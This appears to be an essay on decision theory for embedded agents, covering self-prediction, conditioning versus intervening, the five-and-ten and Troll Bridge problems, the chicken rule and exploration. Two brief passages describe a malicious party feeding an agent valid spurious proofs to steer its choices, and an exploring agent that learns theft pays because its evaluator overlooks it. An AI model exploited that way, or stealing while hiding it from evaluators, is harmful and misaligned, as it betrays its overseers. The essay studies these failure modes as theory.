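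The same reply applies to the slot machines. The imitator chooses an arm using only the history it has seen, plus chance. Given that history, the probability of its choice is the same whichever arm is best, so the factor of 6 should have been 1. Ortega and colleagues' derivation replaces the expert's probability for the act with one that doesn't depend on the hidden state, so that probability cancels. Their intervention therefore gives the same result as conditioning with the right probabilities.

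But the two methods disagree when the agent may have known where the prize was. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its pick came from such knowledge, which it can't otherwise detect, and an 80% chance that the pick was random. Conditioning on the pick gives a probability of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 that the prize is in the chosen box. Intervening leaves the probability at 0.5, which discards a small amount of evidence. When the agent opens the box, it also learns about its own pick. If it finds a frog, it can conclude that it was guessing, and if it finds the prize, its credence that it knew rises from 0.2 to 1/3.

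### When the agent can't see what moved it

The reply assumes that the agent knows how its acts depend on things it can't observe. Everitt and colleagues discuss a parasite that infects half of all agents and makes its hosts fond of cats. An infected agent pets a kitten with probability 0.8, and a healthy one with probability 0.2.

An agent that has just petted a kitten, and has no other relevant evidence, should become 80% confident that it has the parasite. If it regards the petting as an intervention, it stays at 50%. Suppose the agent loses 10 units of utility if it has the illness and leaves it untreated, and 6 if it gets treatment. At 80% confidence, the expected loss from doing nothing is 8, so the agent should get treatment. An agent that stays at 50% calculates an expected loss of only 5 and wrongly goes without. This doesn't settle whether the agent should have avoided the kitten,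 which depends on how to use credences about acts it has not yet chosen.

If the agent felt a craving to pet the kitten, and the parasite influences petting only through the craving, then petting the kitten gives the agent no further evidence about whether it has the parasite. In general, conditioning and intervening agree once the agent has accounted for everything that links the hidden state to the act. When the agent cannot observe part of that link, conditioning is the better rule, but only if the agent uses probabilities that are right for an agent like itself.

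Those probabilities can be hard to find. The figures of 80% and 20% might come from people who never think about parasites. An agent that decided by tossing a coin learns nothing from the result about whether it is infected. If it can't remember whether it tossed a coin or acted like everyone else, and finds these equally likely, its probability of petting is 0.65 if infected and 0.35 if healthy. After petting, it should be 65% confident that it is infected. The agent has to get the figure of one half for the coin toss from whatever it knows about how it makes decisions, because the evidential reply does not supply it.

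*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a case where ignoring evidence from one's own past actions would be dangerous. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. If the robot treats its actions purely as choices, it never learns that a room corrupts them, so it keeps going back in, planning to behave properly this time. A robot that also predicts its own actions can learn from past misbehaviour that its plans don't work in that room.

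But an agent that is unsure how it will act may also trust itself too little. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent that swims well wants to reach another island but isn't certain that it would choose to swim after jumping in. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, drowning is worth −100 and staying put is worth 0. The agent jumps only if it is more than about 91% sure that it would swim. If it starts out less sure, it stays put and never learns whether it would have swum. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself would choose almost as well as possible, but he has since marked the proof as broken.

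### Three rules for many steps

For an agent that acts repeatedly, let h be the history so far, including the agent's past acts, s the hidden state, a the next act, e the next observation, and π the agent's policy from now on. Everitt and colleagues' three rules predict the next observation as follows:

- Causal: P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a)
- Evidential on the next act: P(e | h, a) = Σ P(s | h, a) × P(e | s, h, a)
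- Evidential on the whole policy: P(e | h, π) = Σ P(s | h, π) × P(e | s, h, π)

Each sum runs over the hidden states. The agent multiplies the probability of each observation by the value of that observation plus the value of what it expects afterwards, and adds up the results. It works backwards from its last step, so it plans only acts it would still choose when the time came.

All three rules condition on past acts, because h includes them. A CDT agent in this framework treats the act it is considering as an intervention, but treats the act as evidence once it has taken it. CDT therefore doesn't imply that past acts should be treated as interventions, which is how Ortega and colleagues treat them. Their rule corrects a model that contains someone else's probabilities for those acts.

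Intervening on future acts gives no evidence about the hidden state, so the causal rule is the same whether the agent intervenes on one act or all of them. Everitt and colleagues use a longer version of the parasite problem to show that the two evidential rules can disagree. The agent may first see a doctor, which lowers its utility by 4 and removes the parasite. If it skips the doctor, it always meets a kitten if healthy and meets one with probability 0.2 if infected. The illness lowers its utility by 10, and petting a kitten raises it by 1. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet a kitten, so they compare seeing the doctor with the policy "no doctor, no petting".

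The first evidential agent updates only on not seeing the doctor, which is no evidence about whether it has the parasite. It assigns probability 0.4 to meeting no kitten, in which case it is ill. If it meets one and doesn't pet it, the probability that it is ill is 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth −10 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.6/21, or about −4.3, so it pays for the doctor. The second agent also updates on its policy of not petting kittens, which lowers its credence that it is infected. It values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and stays at home.

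The figure of −3.5 depends on an odd detail of the formal model, though. An agent that meets no kitten still makes a second choice between "yes" and "no", which has no effect. It is equally likely to choose either, and the policy specifies "no". Conditioning on the policy therefore removes half of the worlds without a kitten, and the agent is infected in all such worlds. Without this second choice, the value becomes −5.1 and the second agent sees the doctor too.

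| How the agent evaluates "no doctor, no petting" | Value | Does it see the doctor (−4)? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the next act | −4.3 | Yes |
| Condition on the policy, with the idle choice | −3.5 | No |
| Condition on the policy, without the idle choice | −5.1 | Yes |
| Condition on the disposition "I would not pet a kitten" | −2.0 | No |

The second evidential rule keeps every history consistent with the policy, including those in which the agent meets no kitten. This amounts to conditioning on the material conditional "no kitten, or I don't pet it", which has the faults we saw in the lamp example. In the last row, each world instead includes a fact about what the agent would do if it met a kitten, as in the Happy Dance problem. If infected and healthy agents are disposed not to pet with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 respectively, conditioning on this disposition lowers the probability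 of infection to 0.2. Everitt and colleagues describe this reasoning in words, but their formula doesn't implement it.

The causal rule depends on the model in a different way. One can replace the hidden states with a single state and ordinary randomness without changing the probability of any sequence of acts and observations. Both evidential rules still give the same answers as before, but the causal rule's answer changes to match that of the first evidential rule. Everitt and colleagues say that the modeller must decide what to put in the hidden state, and that there is no general principle for deciding this.

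### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues use the first evidential rule for their embedded agents, which spread their credence over whole universes. An earlier design, Self-AIXI, keeps separate credences about its own policy and its environment. It updates those about its policy only on its acts and those about its environment only on its observations, so it never learns anything about the environment from its acts.

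Suppose an embedded agent plays a game against another program, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the program is a copy of itself in the same situation and a 20% chance that it moves at random. The agent started out equally likely to cooperate or defect. It has now cooperated but hasn't seen the other program's move. It should assign probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 to the other program having cooperated, because the same code probably produced both moves. Self-AIXI would stay at 0.5, as would an agent that treated its past move as an intervention.

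Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent's predictions converge to the truth if its credences have a "grain of truth", which roughly means that the agent gives some weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself. The imitator at the slot machines gave the actual universe no weight, because it only considered universes in which an informed expert was choosing the arms. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that more rounds would have helped. An agent that also gave some credence to being an ignorant learner could have found out that it was one.

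It is hard to give agents a grain of truth about each other. If one agent adds the other's policy to the possibilities it considers, its own best policy may change to one the other agent has not considered. To solve this, Meulemans and colleagues describe a universal predictor that can reason about programs that use it, and prove that such a predictor exists.

When agents with a grain of truth interact, they end up close to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this state, each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its beliefs, including those about how its acts correlate with the other agents' acts. This allows cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players know that they are exact copies, each can expect the other to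 cooperate if it does. In a Nash equilibrium, where each player treats the other's strategy as fixed, both defect.

The agents don't need to be told that they are similar. Meulemans and colleagues consider a prior that favours universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. They prove that under this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

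But correct predictions don't guarantee good choices. The convergence theorem covers the observations that follow the acts an agent takes. The agent can still be wrong about what would have happened if it had done something else, and that false belief can keep it from trying the alternative.

### Learning from the results

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies how an agent's beliefs about cause and effect change as it acts on them. The paper treats each act as an intervention, so the agent learns only from what follows it, as under Ortega and colleagues' rule.

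Updating on an action one has already taken can correct a false belief. In one example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects hunting to reduce the number of cobras, but people breed them instead and some escape. In the formal version, the governor expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, and he gets −5. He had given this result a probability of zero, so he can't use ordinary conditioning. Halpern and colleagues therefore give each agent fallback credences to adopt when something it had ruled out happens. The governor's fallback is the correct model, so he cancels the bounty.

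In another example, feedback preserves the false belief. A tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members are certain that otherwise the sun won't rise. The sun rises each time, so they have no reason to change their minds. The sunrise is no evidence that the ritual works, because the correct model also predicts it. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the agent's act is the best one given its beliefs and the act's results leave those beliefs unchanged.

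Some doubt could lead the tribe to skip the ritual as a test. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10, the ritual costs 1, and one morning without a sunrise would do no lasting harm. If the tribe values each day at 99% of the one before, it should skip the ritual once if it thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that the sun will rise anyway. If it values each day at 90% of the one before, that chance would have to be more than about 47%. A tribe that is certain the sun won't rise without the ritual sees no value in the test, however much it cares about the future.

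Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent eventually reaches a steady state if results don't depend on chance and its starting set of models includes the true one. If chance is involved, it may never settle. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. It considers two models, one in which right wins 75% of the time and left wins 50%, and another with the figures reversed. Both actually win 50% of the time. While the agent chooses right, one win and one loss together multiply the odds of the first model relative to the second by (0.75/0.5) × (0.25/0.5) = 0.75. The agent eventually concludes that left is better and switches, but then the same thing happens with left. It keeps switching forever because neither model is true and no result rules either out.

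## Using predictions of a choice one has yet to make

Once an agent has acted, it can condition on the act as it would on any other fact. Philosophers disagree about whether it can do anything similar with an act it is still considering. Some deny that it can have any credence in such an act.

### Betting on one's own choice

Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to assign subjective probabilities to things under one's own control. Isaac Levi later defended much the same view with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann 2023) reviews their arguments, several of which concern bets. Credence is traditionally measured by betting, so an agent that will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains has a credence of 0.3 in rain. This method fails when the agent can decide whether the ticket pays.

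Suppose an agent values an evening at home at $10 and a walk at $7, and someone offers it a ticket that pays only if it walks. It will buy the ticket and walk if the profit on the ticket is more than $3.

| Price of ticket | Payment if the agent walks | Price per dollar of payment | Value of walking with the ticket | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $6 | $0.17 | $12 | Yes |
| $95 | $100 | $0.95 | $12 | Yes |
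| $1 | $3 | $0.33 | $9 | No |

The agent accepts one ticket at 95 cents per dollar and refuses another at 33 cents. It cares only about the profit, so no price per dollar can count as its credence that it will walk.

In Levi's version of the argument, the agent reports a credence p that it will walk, and receives 1 − (1 − p)² dollars if it walks and 1 − p² dollars if it doesn't. If walking were outside its control, it would do best on average by reporting its true credence. But since it controls whether it walks, it can get the full dollar by reporting 0 and staying at home, which it prefers to walking anyway. Levi concluded that an agent with credences about its present options must already have ruled out all but the best of them, so the principles of rational choice can't be used to rule out any more options.

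Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek reply that the bet changes what it is supposed to measure. Without a ticket, the agent in the table would probably have stayed at home, but the offer of a $5 profit makes it likely to walk. So betting is a poor way to measure credences about one's own acts, but such credences may still exist. Rabinowicz adds that the argument would also rule out credences about what one will do next month, since someone could sell tickets on that too, and Levi and Spohn's supporters generally want to keep those credences. James Joyce answers Levi that an agent's certainty at the end of its deliberation doesn't show that it was certain while deliberating.

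These replies defeat the betting argument, but Spohn also complained that credences about one's present options are useless, because an agent picks the act it likes best however probable that act is. He is nearly right. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, an EDT agent values taking one box the same whether it began 1% or 99% confident that it would do so. A CDT agent's values do depend on its confidence. If it is 90% confident that it will take one box, it gives the million a probability of 0.82, and values taking one box at $820,000 and taking both at $821,000. It still prefers taking both, but in other problems a change in these credences can change which act it prefers.

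Rabinowicz suggests a modest use for act credences: an agent can spend less time evaluating options it is unlikely to choose. Joyce thinks an agent needs act credences to regard itself as having a choice. On his account, an agent takes an act to be available if it is sure that deciding on the act would bring it about, and it can't have credences about its decisions without also having credences about the acts.

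### Control as tracking

Herrmann's position lies between these two camps. He objects that Levi and Spohn leave the agent's acts out of its model of the world, although acts are events like any others. He also objects that Joyce and Hájek say the agent is able to do things it is certain it won't do, although this ability makes no difference in any world the agent considers possible.

He proposes to define control by how the agent's credences change. An agent sees itself as controlling a matter if the probability it assigns to the matter tracks how desirable it finds the matter. Roughly, when the agent learns something that makes an act more desirable, its credence that it will do the act goes up.

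Suppose an agent prefers to walk if it is sunny and stay at home if it rains, and thinks there is a 70% chance of sun. Before it hears the forecast, its credence that it will walk is about 0.7. A reliable forecast of sun makes walking the better option and raises this credence to nearly 1, while a forecast of rain lowers it to nearly 0. Learning that it has an important meeting gives the agent more reason to want its train to be on time, but doesn't make a punctual train more probable. The agent therefore sees itself as controlling whether it walks, but not whether the train is on time. A marathon runner who may give up halfway has partial control, because good reasons to finish make finishing more probable but not certain.

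The definition explains how an agent can have credences about its choice while deliberating, since it is unsure what it will do while it still has something relevant to learn. Herrmann concedes to Levi that once the agent has taken everything into account, it no longer has a choice in the sense Levi wanted.

Tracking may also be too weak to count as control. Suppose a child knows that her parents always pick the better school. When she learns that a school is better, she becomes more confident that she will go there, but her parents make the choice. Herrmann mentions that one could use causal probabilities instead, which would require what the agent learns to cause the improvement. That would exclude the child's case, but the agent would then need beliefs about causes as well as ordinary credences.

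### Present choices and later ones

Even if an agent can have a credence about its present choice, it may not be able to use that credence as a reason. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White gives the example of deciding whether to get up when you judge that you will probably stay in bed. If you took this prediction as a reason to get up and did so, the prediction would be false and the reason would disappear. The prediction is no better as a reason to stay in bed, because you can make it false by getting up.

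"If I phone my mother, I will say something cruel" predicts a choice you will face after she answers, while you are now deciding whether to phone. You can use this prediction without contradicting Levi's or Spohn's argument about the usefulness of act credences, and Levi limits his thesis to the choice at hand.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes the question of whether you will do something, which evidence answers, from the question of whether to do it, which reasons for acting answer. If a friend who knows you well tells you that you will adopt a child, and you believe her, you still have to work through the reasons and decide. Trusting her prediction needn't stop you from deciding, and you may trust it more as you come to see the reasons she expected you to find convincing.

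Hieronymi thinks deliberation is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on you, whether or not you are sure what the outcome will be. For example, someone may have a 30% chance of developing a genetic illness that nothing can prevent. They don't know whether they will get it, but they have no decision to make about it.

A prediction about a later choice can also make a present decision difficult. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and you don't have to drink it to be paid. By noon the payment will be settled and you will have no reason to drink, so you predict that you won't. It therefore seems you can't form the intention tonight.

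Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, answers that this prediction assumes you will decide again at noon. If you can decide tonight and rely on yourself not to reconsider, then tonight's decision causes both the payment and the drinking, and is worth making. Spohn shows this by adding the decision to the causal graph as a separate node, since ordinary graphs contain only the act.

### Professor Procrastinate

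An editor has invited Professor Procrastinate to write a review. He is the best person to write it and has the time, but he knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish. If he declines, the editor will find a less qualified reviewer.

Actualists hold that what he ought to do now depends on what he would actually do later, so he should decline. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended this view in 1986. Possibilists reply that he should accept, because accepting and then writing the review is the best course open to him, and only his own will would prevent it.

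Two arguments support the possibilists. David Enoch points out that if someone tells you to save a drowning child, "but I'm not gonna" is not a valid reply. Berislav Marušić argues that people who predict their own voluntary acts from evidence avoid making a decision, because they treat something that is up to them as though it weren't.

White has a good answer to both. Enoch's example shows that being unwilling to do something now doesn't cancel your reasons to do it, but Procrastinate may be willing today. He predicts that he will abandon today's resolution next month, when today's decision can no longer prevent it. He can admit that the delay will be his own fault and still doubt that he can rule it out now. Using the prediction also doesn't mean ignoring the reasons for writing the review. If the review were important enough, he should accept even with a poor chance of finishing.

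White doesn't think a prediction of failure excuses everything, though. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. A friend has told him one, and he reasons that he will give it away eventually, so he might as well do it now and get a laugh. If he is right about himself, telling now may have the higher expected value. But the laugh was always a reason to tell the secret, and loyalty outweighed it. White argues that Pierre's weakness shouldn't give the laugh any new weight.

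He therefore proposes an "anti-opportunism constraint". If you settle for a second-best course because you expect to fail at the best one, you may count an advantage of the second-best course only if it doesn't also favour that course over the best one. Emailing your mother instead of phoning her satisfies the constraint if you do it to spare her feelings, since a kind phone call would spare them too.

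Suppose the review is worth 10 if Procrastinate writes it, 5 if somebody else does and 0 if nobody does. Declining would also let him spend the month at the beach, which is worth 2. He would miss that if he accepted, even if he never finished the review. The beach is a reason to prefer declining over writing the review, so White's constraint excludes it. The table weighs the remaining reasons by expected value, which White doesn't require.

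| Chance that he finishes | Value of accepting | Value of declining, with the beach | Value of declining, without it | Choice if the beach counts | Choice under White's constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 7 | 5 | Decline | Decline |
| 0.6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | Decline | Accept |
| 0.8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | Accept | Accept |

A possibilist would tell Procrastinate to accept in every row. White's constraint changes the answer only in the middle row, where he would be using his unreliability as an excuse for a holiday.

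Hieronymi also thinks that Procrastinate may decline. He should first look for a way to make himself finish, such as a side bet he will lose if he doesn't. If he can't find one, declining is the next best thing, and accepting in the hope that his resolve will hold this time would be irresponsible. In her view, his fault is a lack of unity, because he can't count on his later self to act on the reasons he sees now, and using the prediction to plan around that fault is not a further mistake.

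She and White both accept a variation on Pierre's case in which he reveals the secret now because he would otherwise let it out when it could do his friend more harm. By revealing it now, he reduces the damage done by his weakness.

Patty, a smoker, is a harder case for White. She is trying to quit but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes, because she will probably start again and would then save $10. The constraint doesn't rule out her reasoning, since saving money doesn't conflict with quitting, but keeping the packet makes quitting harder. Expected value may be enough to explain her mistake. If she has an 80% chance of relapse, throwing the packet away costs her about $8 on average. If throwing it away also raises her chance of quitting by one percentage point, she should do it as long as quitting is worth more than $800 to her. White is unsure whether there should also be a rule against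 undermining one's own efforts.

### "I choose well, so this must be good"

To decide whether to accept, Procrastinate has to suppose that he does, which can mislead him. He is sensible, so he would accept only if he expected to finish. If he expected to finish, perhaps he would be a more dutiful person who really would finish. Schwarz's *Why would you do that?* (2019) points out that supposing he accepts therefore makes accepting look like a good idea.

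Gary Drescher gave a simpler version, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. An agent knows that it always maximises utility. It has several possible acts, and act i is worth i. After working out that act 7 is worth 7, it considers act 6. It reasons that if it chose act 6 over act 7, act 6 would have to be worth at least 7, although act 6 is actually worth 6.

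Or suppose a professor wonders whether to slash the tyres of his own car. He is sensible, so if he did it, he must have had an excellent reason. Perhaps the car had gone into a river and he needed the air in the tyres.

Suppose he thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he has an excellent reason to slash the tyres that he hasn't noticed yet, and that if he has one, he will notice it in time and slash them. Without such a reason, the chance that he slashes them is 1 in a million. The probability that he has an excellent reason, given that he slashes the tyres, is then about 0.99. If slashing is worth 1,000 with a reason and −500 without one, its expected value given that he does it is about 985.

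An onlooker who found the slashed tyres would be right to infer that the professor had an excellent reason for slashing them. The professor could infer the same if he had slashed them and then forgotten why. But he can't use the inference to decide whether to slash them, because he has noticed no reason so far, and if he slashed them now he would be doing so without one.

#### Describing the act more fully

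One remedy is to keep conditioning but describe the act more fully. If the professor conditions on "I slash the tyres, having noticed no reason to", the value falls to −500, because he would have noticed a reason if he had one.

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, shows how an incomplete description of an act can mislead. Suppose you get a reward worth 10 for closing your eyes unintentionally and a punishment worth −10 for closing them on purpose. You sensibly decide to keep them open, so if they close, it is probably by accident. If that probability is 0.95, "I close my eyes" has an expected value of 9. But if you decide to close them, you close them on purpose, which is worth −10. Schwarz notes that the same mistake can arise in CDT if we suppose that the act happens in the way it would most probably have come about.

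But a fuller description may leave the agent unable to condition on some acts. Drescher's agent knows that act 7 is better than act 6 and that it always chooses the best act, so it gives choosing act 6 a probability of zero and cannot condition on choosing it.

#### Intervening on the choice

Yudkowsky's solution is to intervene on the output of the agent's decision procedure, as in his timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. Supposing that the agent takes act 6 then gives no evidence about how the acts compare, so act 6 keeps its value of 6. Predictors' forecasts still change with the output, as in FDT.

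Drescher agreed that this avoids the mistake. He had meant his example to show that any theory must say which facts to hold fixed when an agent supposes an act. But Yudkowsky's answer requires a causal graph that includes links between computations, and he admits that finding such a graph is extremely difficult in general.

Even with the right graph, it may be unclear what the supposed act would be like. Schwarz considers someone who is afraid of heights and stays away from a cliff edge. Say the view from the edge is worth 5 and the fear would be worth −20. If supposing that they go also means supposing that they had a motive to go, then in the supposed case they are presumably not afraid, and going is worth 5. Evaluating acts this way gives people a reason to do whatever they would enjoy if they were different.

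If they keep their fear, going is worth −15, which is the right answer. But then they walk to the edge despite having every reason not to. In real life, someone who noticed themselves doing this would turn round at once and perhaps see a doctor, but neither response should count when they decide whether to go.

A commenter on Schwarz's post proposed holding certain background facts fixed. In the cliff case, the person's beliefs and desires don't suddenly change, and they have some reason for going to the edge that keeps them walking. In Procrastinate's case, the fixed facts include his inability to stick to plans. Schwarz asked what happens if the person has no reason at all to go to the edge, and what they would think they were doing there, but the exchange didn't settle this.

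Holding motives fixed is still the better policy, because choosing an act doesn't give the agent the motives that would have made it sensible. But the agent has to leave out side effects that arise only because the supposition is odd, such as the visit to the doctor, and there is no general rule for identifying them.

### When a self-prediction can be a premise

You may use a prediction about yourself as a premise if it concerns a later choice that you can't settle now, and if your reasons for the fallback wouldn't also have favoured it over the best course. For example, Procrastinate may decline because he won't finish, as long as he would still decline if he ignored the beach.

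A prediction about your present choice is not a reason for or against that choice, because you can make the prediction false by choosing differently. EDT still lets you ask what each act would be evidence of, as long as you describe the act as something you would do with the motives and information you have now. For example, if slashing your tyres looks sensible only once you suppose that you slash them, you have no reason to do it.

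## Being certain of one's own action

An agent that thinks for long enough may work out what it will do before it does it. It then assigns probability zero to its other options, so conditioning on any of them means dividing by zero.

Material conditionals don't help either. An agent that can prove it won't take A can prove both "if I take A, I will get nothing" and "if I take A, I will get a million dollars". An agent that chooses by looking for such proofs may therefore reject a good option based on a conditional that is true only because the agent rejects that option.

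### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show how this happens in the simplest choice they can think of. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The universe is a short program that pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10. The agent is a program too, and it knows both programs. It works like this:

1. Spend a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
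2. On finding such a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

If the agent searches long enough for a proof, it always takes the $5, even though one would expect it to find no proof that favours the $5 and so to take the $10.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which is about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", then it can prove S. A consistent system therefore can't prove that statement for every S, because proving it for "0 = 1" would let the system prove that 0 = 1. This is surprising because the statement sounds like something a sensible system should accept for every S.

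Now let S be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The agent eventually finds the proof and, because 5 is more than 0, takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of S is true. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. This follows from the two programs, so the agent's own logic can prove it.
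5. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

S is true, but the agent is wrong to use it to compare the bills, since its second half is true only because the agent leaves the $10 behind. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious counterfactual. Such a counterfactual makes an act look bad, so the agent avoids the act and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent only finds the same proof again.

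People can have equally absurd beliefs about acts they won't take. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may think they would have to be blind to take the $5. This belief is harmless because it is about the worse bill, whereas the formal agent's absurd belief is about the better one.

The agent's program is lopsided, since finding a proof can only lead it to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider a fairer agent that looks for any proof of what the two acts pay and takes the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the correct payoffs have very short proofs. But if we replace the universe with an equivalent program whose output is harder to work out, the correct proof gets longer, while the spurious one barely does because it bypasses the details of the universe's code. The agent may then find the spurious proof first.

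Somebody could also exploit the problem deliberately. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that checks a proof supplied from outside and, if the proof is valid, takes the act it shows to be best. A malicious supplier can then make the agent choose badly by giving it a valid proof. The paper credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs were a problem.

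### Acting against any proof of what one will do

The oldest remedy is the chicken rule. Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether its logic proves that it won't take some act. If so, it takes that act at once. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives this rule to an updateless agent that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a sentence has a proof.

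The rule blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose S had a proof. The universe's program makes it easy to prove that taking the $10 pays $10, and S implies that taking it pays $0. Together these would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take it, so S would be false. A proof of S no longer makes S true, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

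The agent has to be willing to do something terrible if it ever proves that it won't. If its logic proves only true things about programs, it never finds such a proof, because it would respond by doing the terrible thing, which would make the proof's conclusion false. But the agent gives up some self-knowledge, since it can't prove that it will take the $10, even though an onlooker with a stronger logic may be able to.

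In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen studied agents that look for proofs in a simple order and know that order. He showed that acting against potential spurious proofs is the only way to guarantee that these agents choose optimally.

The chicken rule stops the agent from ruling out any act, but it doesn't give the agent a sensible reason for taking a bad one. When the agent supposes that it takes an act it would normally reject, the most likely explanation may be that its logic has failed and triggered the rule.

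### Acting at random

An agent that runs on real hardware can never be certain what it will do, because a cosmic ray might flip a bit in its memory. Every act then has a nonzero probability, so the agent can condition on any of them. But conditioning on an act it almost never takes may tell it only what happens when it is broken. Demski and Garrabrant, like Soares and Fallenstein, give the example of an agent that almost always takes one option and would take the other only if a cosmic ray had damaged it.

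Suppose the left road is worth 5 and the right road is worth 10, but a damaged agent has to pay 8 to have itself reset. If only damaged agents go right, going right is worth 10 − 8 = 2, so a healthy agent goes left, and it remains true that only damaged agents go right. If a cosmic ray damages the agent and sends it right with probability c, and the agent goes right while healthy with probability q, going right is worth 10 − 8c/(c + q). That is more than 5 whenever q is above 0.6c. So if the chance of damage is one in a million, an equally small chance of going right while healthy is enough for the agent to conclude that the right road is better.

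Epsilon-exploration provides that chance. The agent takes each act at random with a small probability ε and learns what follows. It must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could again prove what it will do on ordinary rounds, and it might also treat what it learns from exploring as irrelevant to those rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different act whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

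Exploration works well with a logical inductor, which uses market-like prices as credences in uncomputed facts. Garrabrant and colleagues show that these prices cover the outputs of long-running programs and the prices themselves, and that the inductor learns patterns of truth and falsehood over time. Suppose an agent that uses a logical inductor faces the five-and-ten problem every day, and some traders bet that the $10 bill pays nothing if the agent takes it. If the agent never takes it, these traders never lose money, and the false belief can persist. But if the agent takes it at random on 1% of days, they lose about ten times in 1,000 days, and the price moves towards the truth.

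Once the agent has learned which bill is better, exploring costs it money. If it takes the $5 on 1% of days, it loses 5 cents a day on average. The agent also needs many similar problems to learn from, and it can't safely explore an act that might kill it.

A more serious objection is that exploration shows only what happens when the agent does something by accident. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. Suppose the job is worth 100 and a theft adds 50. If the agent steals only when it explores, the interviewer may overlook this as an anomaly and hire it. The agent then finds that it gets 150 when it steals and concludes that it should steal, even though the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that steals on purpose.

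### The Troll Bridge problem

*Troll Bridge*, an online essay that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case where the chicken rule itself leads to a bad proof. An agent can reach its destination by crossing a bridge, which is worth 10, or by wading through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses the bridge for a dumb reason, a troll blows it up with the agent on it, which is worth −10.

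In the clearest version, the agent maximises expected utility but crosses if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. This is the chicken rule for an agent with credences. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. The agent is certain of whatever it can prove, and it reasons as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10, and suppose I cross.
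2. Given the proof, I expected −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream, so I didn't cross because it looked better.
3. I must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blew up the bridge and I got −10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The agent is now certain that the bridge would explode, so it wades through the stream. If it had thought there was a one-in-a-million chance of crossing because of the chicken rule, it should have valued crossing at about 9.99998. The size of the possible loss doesn't affect its decision. According to the essay, the agent would refuse to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in the explosion.

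Exploration doesn't solve the problem, because the troll can also count crossing at random as a dumb reason. The essay argues that exploration is closely related to the chicken rule. The rule "take any act you have proved you won't take" becomes "take any act with probability zero", then "take any act with probability below ε", and finally "take every act with probability ε". With small changes, the same argument works against an exploring agent. The essay reports without proof that an exploring logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it discovers the argument and stops.

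An agent that learns only from rewards, and doesn't reason about proofs, can escape. If it starts out optimistic enough about the bridge, it crosses on purpose, gets a reward of 10 and keeps crossing.

Some readers thought the agent was right to refuse to cross. In an earlier version of the problem, the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is best, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. A consistent logic of this sort can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that had proved the bridge safe would have good reason to worry. The essay concedes that this agent's refusal is understandable, but not that its certainty of an explosion is. An agent that can weigh risks can't justify refusing in this way.

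One reader suggested that the agent's inference suits an onlooker, but that the agent shouldn't use it to decide whether to cross. An onlooker who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its reasoning has gone wrong and expect an explosion. The suggestion is the best diagnosis of the mistake, and it matches the case of the professor and his slashed tyres, but it doesn't tell the agent how to work out what would happen if it crossed.

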